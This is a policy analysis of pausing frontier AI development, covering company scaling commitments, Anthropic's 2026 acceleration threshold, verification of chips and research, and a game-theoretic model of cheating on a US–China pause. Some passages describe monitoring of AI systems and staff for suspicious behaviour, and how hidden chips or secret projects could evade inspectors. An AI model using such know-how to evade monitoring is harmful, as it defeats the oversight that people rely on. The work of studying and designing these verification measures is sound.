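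Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

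The most likely situation is a close race in which some rivals are less careful or nobody knows how careful they are. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The argument is serious, but every leading company can make it about the others.

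OpenAI's commitment was firmer on paper. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of models with "High" capability, and also during the development of models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, and promised to halt further development at that level until it had. But it also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, said that if protections were not ready in time, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions. A 2025 revision added that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

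All three companies have tied at least some of their precautions to what their rivals do. Even so, OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, each time after an incident. Incidents are harder to argue about than test scores, so in practice they may be more likely to trigger a pause, but a pause triggered this way starts only after something has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's threshold of November 2026

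The best test so far of a trigger that a company sets for itself is Anthropic's announcement on 10 November 2026 that it had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The announcement was a line in the prospectus that the company had to file before selling shares to the public.

The policy gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", is to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In the policy's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and methods become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in compute. At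 double speed, a year's progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

This was hard to measure. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

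METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The best estimate was therefore just below the threshold, but the range of uncertainty extended well above and below it. People who looked at much the same evidence reached different conclusions. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated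 a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra thought that it had been (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

In its filing, Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that this has an advantage, because by the time test scores reveal faster progress, the research behind it is already over. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment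 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. For companies at this level, the policy lists ambitious recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone, and separately lists Anthropic's own plans. Those plans include researching how to stop the world's best-resourced attackers, and keeping records of all critical AI development so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company also plans to check its models' behaviour systematically, and wants its own testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It will publish progress reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

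The promises to delay may not have applied either. They apply only if a "highly capable" model exists or is imminent. The safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Even if Anthropic expected a qualifying model soon, it would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead or all its competitors were demonstrably careful.

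Anthropic said that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The result might have been different two years earlier. According to the policy's change log, the October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and in March 2025 the company added a threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before going on, which it might have managed to do.

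This case is evidence against letting companies control their own triggers. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in April and July 2026, and decided when it had crossed it, by which time it had already changed what would follow. It had reasons for each step. The July revision, for instance, clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI was sustaining it, because the aim was to detect progress that feeds on itself. But a rule that a company can change whenever it wants is closer to a plan than a commitment. The case is more encouraging about measurement. An outside evaluator with good access got results close enough to the threshold to make it urgent to ask whether it had been crossed, and a regulator with the same access and the power to order a pause could have acted on them.

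### Starting in stages

Staged plans, such as one version of the MIRI draft agreement, leave the strict limits until later. A government can start on the transparency measures alone by making its own companies report what chips they have and where they are. Building confidence between countries would, in practice, require both the United States and China to take part.

Companies can take some early steps too. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI, and that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. Around the same time, OpenAI wrote that coordination, including slower development at the frontier, would become more important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do,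 but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Promises to pause if rivals do are easier to get than unconditional ones, and in July campaigners planned to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to ask for them. But these promises don't start a pause by themselves. If three companies each promise to stop once the other two have verifiably stopped, all three can keep their word without ever stopping. Someone has to get them to stop at the same time, for instance by setting a date that takes effect when all three have signed and inspectors are in place.

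| Who can start | What they could start | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| One company | A halt to its own training; access for outside evaluators | Rivals catch up |
| Several companies | Shared tests and a joint pause when a model fails | Competition law; companies that don't join |
| One government | A register of chips; an order to domestic companies to stop | Legal powers; foreign developers carry on |
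| The United States and China | Confidence-building, then binding limits | Distrust; inspection methods that are not ready |

Any staged plan risks stopping halfway. Few people would object to registering chips, but banning large training runs would cost companies billions, so governments could complete the easy stages, take credit for them and never get to the hard ones. The early stages would still shorten the time needed to impose a pause in an emergency, which is valuable because, by the arithmetic above, governments would have little warning.

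Negotiators could also combine stages with triggers. They could agree now that the next stage begins on a certain date, or when an independent evaluator finds that progress has reached a certain speed, unless both countries vote to put it off. Delay would then require a joint decision, whereas under most current proposals it is the default. A country that expected to be ahead when the date arrived would have a strong reason to refuse, so the clause would be easiest to agree on while neither side is sure who will be leading.

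## Checking that a pause is kept

During a pause, the United States and China would each want to know that the other had stopped. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) think governments can already check, or soon could, how much compute a developer has, where it is and how much of it goes to training. Most of the detailed plans therefore begin with chips. Governments would take control of newly made chips, find existing ones, put them where inspectors can watch them and find out what they are being used for. If the agreement also bans research, inspectors would have to check on people.

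Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on the rule that if anyone has enough capacity to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control. So a plan has to track new chips, find hidden ones, and make sure nobody misuses the chips that inspectors already watch. They found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on the last task than on the other two.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
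|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite searches for hidden data centres | 6 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Limits on chip production | 2 |
| Moving chips into monitored sites | 1 |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither Aguirre's plan nor PauseAI's "Pause Button" plan includes a way of finding hidden chips. They considered only whether the measures are technically possible, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what anyone would do about a violation.

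### New chips

AI chips depend on very few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

Inspectors would need to count the chips at each stage of production and follow every one until it reaches a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues would halt production at any plant where inspectors can't do this. They point out that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, partly because AI chips have so much fast memory. There is a precedent in arms control, where a 1987 missile treaty allowed inspectors to watch the gates of certain factories for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

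Taiwan is a complication because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections, through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China's chip factories would also have to admit inspectors.

Some controls on chip sales already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling some chips to China. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are, ensure that those customers verify their own customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. Nobody has yet built a record of each chip's movements that both governments can inspect.

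Large numbers of chips have evaded the export controls so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing speed of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total and thinks the true volume is larger. Only the US government was trying to stop this trade. An agreement would require China's government to stop it too, but the US would still have to check that it was doing so.

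### Existing chips

If governments can reliably track new chips, they need to search for the existing ones only once. Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest sites, which hold most of the chips and are the easiest to find. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years. But the treaty text gives every country 120 days to register and consolidate all these clusters, so on the drafters' own timetable most countries would probably miss the deadline.

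Public information, such as company documents and satellite images, is enough to trace many AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others are traceable, which would leave roughly a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for.

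The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most of the chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate is a forecast that assumes both governments can see those records, and nobody has tried such a search.

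Current knowledge of China's chips falls far short of that standard. Epoch's median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5% would be about 30,000. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggled chips is more than forty times that number. American inspectors would therefore need Chinese buyers' records as well as Nvidia's.

A search that misses 30,000 chips could be good enough for Plan A but far from good enough for the MIRI draft. At 40% of their maximum speed, 30,000 H100s would take about 23 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows for a training run. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

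Finding chips also gets harder as the clusters get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that efforts to find hidden data centres stop being effective at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. They call this kind of threshold a measure's enforcement breaking point. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may do better, although a small data centre gives off nothing as distinctive as the seismic waves from a nuclear test.

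Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones don't stop working at such a clear point, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. A lower threshold makes both more expensive, and the cost of monitoring is a factor in Gan's model.

The MIRI draft allows a challenge inspection if someone suspects that a building contains hidden chips. The country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and must accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. That is a serious flaw in a treaty meant for countries that do not trust each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has ever requested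 one.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The MIRI draft allows 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites because an illegal training run would take years on so few chips. If each performs 10^15 operations a second and the run uses 40% of that, the cluster's speed is

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

The times to reach the draft's thresholds for approval and for a ban are then

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

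10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or five years

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years. They assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast.

Algorithmic progress shortens the time 16 chips would need to match the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP training run. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the chips could do it in 20 months if they started a year from now, in under seven months if they started in two years, and in about two months if they started in three. On the drafters' faster assumptions, starting in three years would cut the time to 27 days.

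Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips as a compromise. A lower limit would prevent more training, and they think the technical body might have to reduce it to eight, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own 16 AI chips, which cost about half a million dollars.

### Moving chips to monitored sites

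Most large data centres could stay where they are, and their owners would keep them. Inspectors would add cameras, seals and other equipment. Companies with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a larger monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Plan A also puts chips in licensed data centres, which it calls "whitesites", and each country can send auditors to inspect the other's whitesites.

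Inspectors need to know that the chips on the register are still in the building. Under the MIRI draft, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified that it was destroyed.

This step needs the least new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments would still have to train enough inspectors who understand AI hardware, prepare sites for the chips that have to be moved, and compensate some of the owners.

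### Establishing what the chips are doing

Inspectors have to be able to tell whether a monitored data centre is running an existing chatbot for customers (inference) or training a more powerful model. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. A list of further work for *Plan A* includes developing the capacity to convert data centres to inference only, which engineers have begun but not finished.

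Another method would record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without showing it to the inspectors. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how inspectors would use the records:

1. A device called a network tap, fitted to each cable, computes a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
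2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The company has to put the original data into a sealed computer, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The sealed computer examines the work and releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the chips ran an approved model.

Random checks make this affordable. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

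1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are false, that takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so it would be about the same for the largest data centres. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the same equipment could also check whether a company runs only approved models for permitted uses.

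Engineers are still building the equipment needed to check a pause. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which puts network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computation to check it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, asks whether taps that split the light in a fibre-optic cable leave a strong enough signal, and whether factories could make enough of them in time. *Fides*, an open-source test version of the system, reports that Amodo graded 17 lines of engineering work the method needs and found only four active. Most of the others had not started or were not on track.

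*Introducing Plan A* estimates that preparing the monitoring would take one to two years. That may be possible with government money and urgency, but at the present pace it looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring functions inside the chips to take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready in months. Until such technology works, they want inspectors to have constant physical access to the chips. If the inspectors still can't tell what a chip is doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

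Progress in AI has also made a pause harder to check. In 2025 the drafters thought existing models were not capable enough for running them to contribute much to creating superintelligence. AI now does some of the research, so a data centre that only runs existing models could be doing banned work. Scher suggests using automated classifiers to check what users ask and what models produce. Many companies already do this for other dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Extending the classifiers to AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that they covered all the chips would be much harder. Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only approved models, if they had a reliable way to tell which models can't do the research.

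### Checking on researchers

Research leaves less physical evidence than a training run. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The MIRI limit would let anyone keep twice that capacity without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would often need a bigger cluster to test their ideas, which would make them easier to catch.

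Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that a research ban is being followed, but takes no position on which research to forbid. Eight are for finding or preventing secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Some checks could start soon, because governments already interview people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement on AI could also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Companies could make several employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research was under way. These statements would be cheap to collect but would do little against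 a government determined to break the agreement.

Other methods need development. An AI program could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. Somebody would first have to show that the program was good at finding violations, that nobody could trick it and that it had access to all the code. Reliable lie detectors would also help. American intelligence agencies use lie detectors on their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

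Scher thinks one of the most valuable checks is to review the code for every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Inspectors who had missed the research could still stop people from using its results in the largest data centres. This would not help with a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. A secret project needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people might reveal it, but once AI can do the research alone, the project will need only chips.

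A ban would also deter people whom inspectors would never catch, since most researchers want legal jobs and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies better to human effort than to the work of AI systems, which are easy to copy. Scher remains unsure how well countries could verify a research ban. Methods for doing so are the least developed part of verification, and on present evidence it would be considerably risky for a treaty to rely on them.

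### Secrecy, intrusion and surveillance

Companies and governments may not want foreign inspectors in data centres, which can hold a company's methods, its customers' conversations and military data. Hashes and sealed computers are meant to protect these secrets, and could do so fairly well once the equipment is ready. Secrecy would be hardest to protect in the first years, when the checks would depend on people inside the building.

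The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries might find this unfair. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Harack also argues that researching verification now would reduce costs and security worries later, which is a good reason to fund it even before anyone agrees to a pause.

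Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that they resemble American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. The blog guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated, but that ordinary people would hardly notice. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop or a phone. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on laptops and phones would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which no one could organise secretly.

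Plan A has drawbacks, according to the blog. Companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, governments might have to tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. But users would have more privacy than they do now, because companies could not keep records of their conversations with consumer AI.

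The comparison with medicines works well for registers and factory inspections, but less well for Plan A's requirement that either the United States or China should eventually be able to halt the chips in any data centre. No foreign government can close an American pharmacy, and a country whose hospitals and banks relied on AI might reasonably object to giving a rival that power.

We also learn little from the comparison about a ban on research, which Plan A does not include. The MIRI draft would have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Some of Scher's other options go further, such as monitoring software on work computers and secure offices that researchers could not bring their own phones into. Scher warns that without good safeguards, governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.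 Automated checks that involve a human only when they find something suspicious would be less intrusive, but someone would still have to decide what counts as suspicious.

The surveillance objection grows stronger the longer a pause lasts, if algorithms keep improving. A government that promises never to inspect people's computers would have to slow research on algorithms or end the pause before people could use those computers to develop the AI it prohibits.

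## Whether rival countries would join and stay in

Inspections are useful only if the main countries accept them. A country that pauses alone also gives up some of its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

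In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a mathematical model of two countries, a leader and a follower. Gan uses it to work out how long each could pause without losing too much, and when both would prefer keeping an agreement to cheating on it.

### Pausing alone

Gan measures AI capability, F, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. At 1, it outperforms human scientists in every field. The leader's capability grows at the speed

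φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is the country's compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is when AI of capability F helps with it. Compute doubles every six months. Gan sets ε at one half, so it takes four times as much research compute to double the speed. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the second half of the scale takes only about three of them.

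The follower's capability, F_B, grows at the speed

a + δ(F − F_B)

where a is its own research and the second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it slows down. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the follower needs

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

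months to close a gap of G. For example, a follower that is six months behind and gets four fifths of its progress from diffusion needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The 12 months is an input to the model. Gan took it, along with the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project, and calculated that diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress for both figures to be right. The model therefore shows how a six-month lead could allow a year's pause, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. If very little does, the Americans would have about six months, as Scher and colleagues expect.

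A leader that slows down without stopping can also lose its lead. In the model, it must keep at least 0.85% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead until it reaches the top of the scale. If the leader puts 0.5% of its compute into capability research and a quarter into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

But staying ahead isn't enough to make the world safer. Gan compared several rules that the leader might adopt while the follower kept racing. The rules resemble the AI Futures Project's proposals for American companies, and the risk estimates are based on that group's guess that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

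| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Global risk if the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Does AI research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

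The chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% under the cap on monthly risk, and to 68% under the rule about older models. Both policies nevertheless raise the global risk in the middle column, because they slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, and the world has two very dangerous projects at once, one of them with weaker safety research. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period, which gives the follower less opportunity to catch up.

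The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for instance by stopping its project. Without that assumption, the two rules no longer raise global risk, but almost nothing the leader does alone reduces it much.

A joint pause reduces risk more than the leader pausing alone, mainly because it can last longer. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, a 12-month joint pause leaves a global risk of 27%, hardly lower than the 29% for the leader pausing alone. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%. If the other country carries on after the first has finished, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%. Most of the estimated benefit of a joint pause therefore depends on whether the other country carries on.

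### Agreeing to pause

In the second part of the model, each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan gives each possible result a value:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These values come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries expect to split evenly unless one cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both develop AI.

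Without inspections, advancing is better whatever the other country does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. Monitoring changes this by making cheating risky. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window, the time in which the other country can still usefully react, is w months. The chance of discovering the cheat in time is

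1 − e^(−mw)

If cheating is discovered, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. At a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. For the chance of discovery to be at least that high, m has to be at least 0.383/w.

Each country also has to be willing to pay. Both gain 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each of them, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. In general, if P is the value of a joint pause, R the value of a race, S the value of a successful cheat and c the cost of monitoring, an agreement is possible only when

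(1/w) × ln((S − R)/(P − R)) ≤ (P − R)/c

The left side of the condition is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for. When the countries differ, there must be enough monitoring to deter the one more tempted to cheat, but no more than the one less willing to pay will fund. With Gan's numbers, the condition holds if the window is at least 6.89 months.

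A 32% chance of discovery is low for a treaty about a technology that might kill everyone, since a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. The threat works because the governments in Gan's model compare average results and are indifferent to risk. If a government insisted that the other side have at most a 10% chance of cheating successfully, it would need an m of 0.19 on the first day, more than three times what either country would pay for.

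### Why time runs out

During the pause, AI capability stays fixed but compute keeps growing. A trailing country that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up faster and the leading country has less time to react. Countries then need to check for cheating more often, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
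|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Someone comparing only the two countries' best models would see no change in the gap between them.

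The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
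| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the agreement still holds at month 31.8 if the cost is halved. The model doesn't apply after that, because the pause would end before any new cheating could succeed.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause more valuable without making cheating more attractive. In the basic example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader at full speed. If the agreement requires the follower to keep up with the leader, the simulated risk under a 36-month joint pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% risk in the payoffs, which shortens the window the agreement needs from 6.89 months to 5.44. The requirement remains worthwhile unless checking the safety work adds more than 27%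 to the cost of monitoring.

The result for equal compute suggests that the two countries would need more monitoring as they became more alike, rather than being able to rely more on trust. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement between them possible at the start. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research could narrow the gap before a pause by speeding up diffusion. It should also make secret work easier to notice, but Gan does not estimate which effect would be larger.

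Even when an agreement is possible, the countries might not keep it. A country that expects the other to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing, so two suspicious governments could sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and race anyway. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because neither country would gain by changing its choice alone. A public plan could serve as a focal point for mutual pausing.

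No evidence supports the values of 1 and 4 for survival and control, or the 27 for monitoring, and Gan calls them illustrative. The dates depend heavily on such choices. When Gan replaced the assumed catastrophe risks with those from the simulation, a race started at the beginning of the pause had an 80% chance of catastrophe. A government that caught its rival cheating would then rather wait than race too, so its threat to restart wasn't credible. The threat became credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement was possible only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because a pause is less beneficial. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would survive. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it depends only on growing compute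 and a frozen gap.

### Plan A's five years

Plan A would have the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development at about the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. Month 18.9 is less than a third of the way through that pause. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow a thousandfold in five years. By Gan's equations, that growth would let a follower catch up in about five weeks near the end of the pause, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the basic example.

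However, Gan assumes the follower can cheat with its whole research programme. If inspectors under Plan A were watching 98.5% of its chips, as the AI Futures Project expects, the follower could cheat only with the hidden 1.5%, and its own research would run at about 12% of full speed (the square root of 0.015). Research capacity doubles every year in the model, so this is equivalent to a three-year delay. The window would shrink to 6.89 months at about month 55 instead of month 18.9, which would be too late for the cheat to succeed before the pause ended.

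If inspectors missed a third of the chips, roughly the share of China's compute that smugglers are thought to have supplied, the limit would come at about month 28. So Plan A's pause depends on inspectors finding enough of the chips and being able to tell when a declared data centre is doing banned research. Limiting the production of new chips would also help a lot, because the window shrinks only as fast as compute grows.

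The comparison is also rough because the pause in Gan's example comes much earlier on the capability scale than Plan A's would. But governments would have had six years of practice between the deal and the pause, which ought to make inspections cheaper.

### Penalties and assurances

In Gan's model, the only penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. This punishes both countries and ends the pause, so plans include other penalties.

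Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs as ways a coalition could pressure other countries. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt projects that might lead to superintelligence. Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress any other developer if both countries were very worried about superintelligence.

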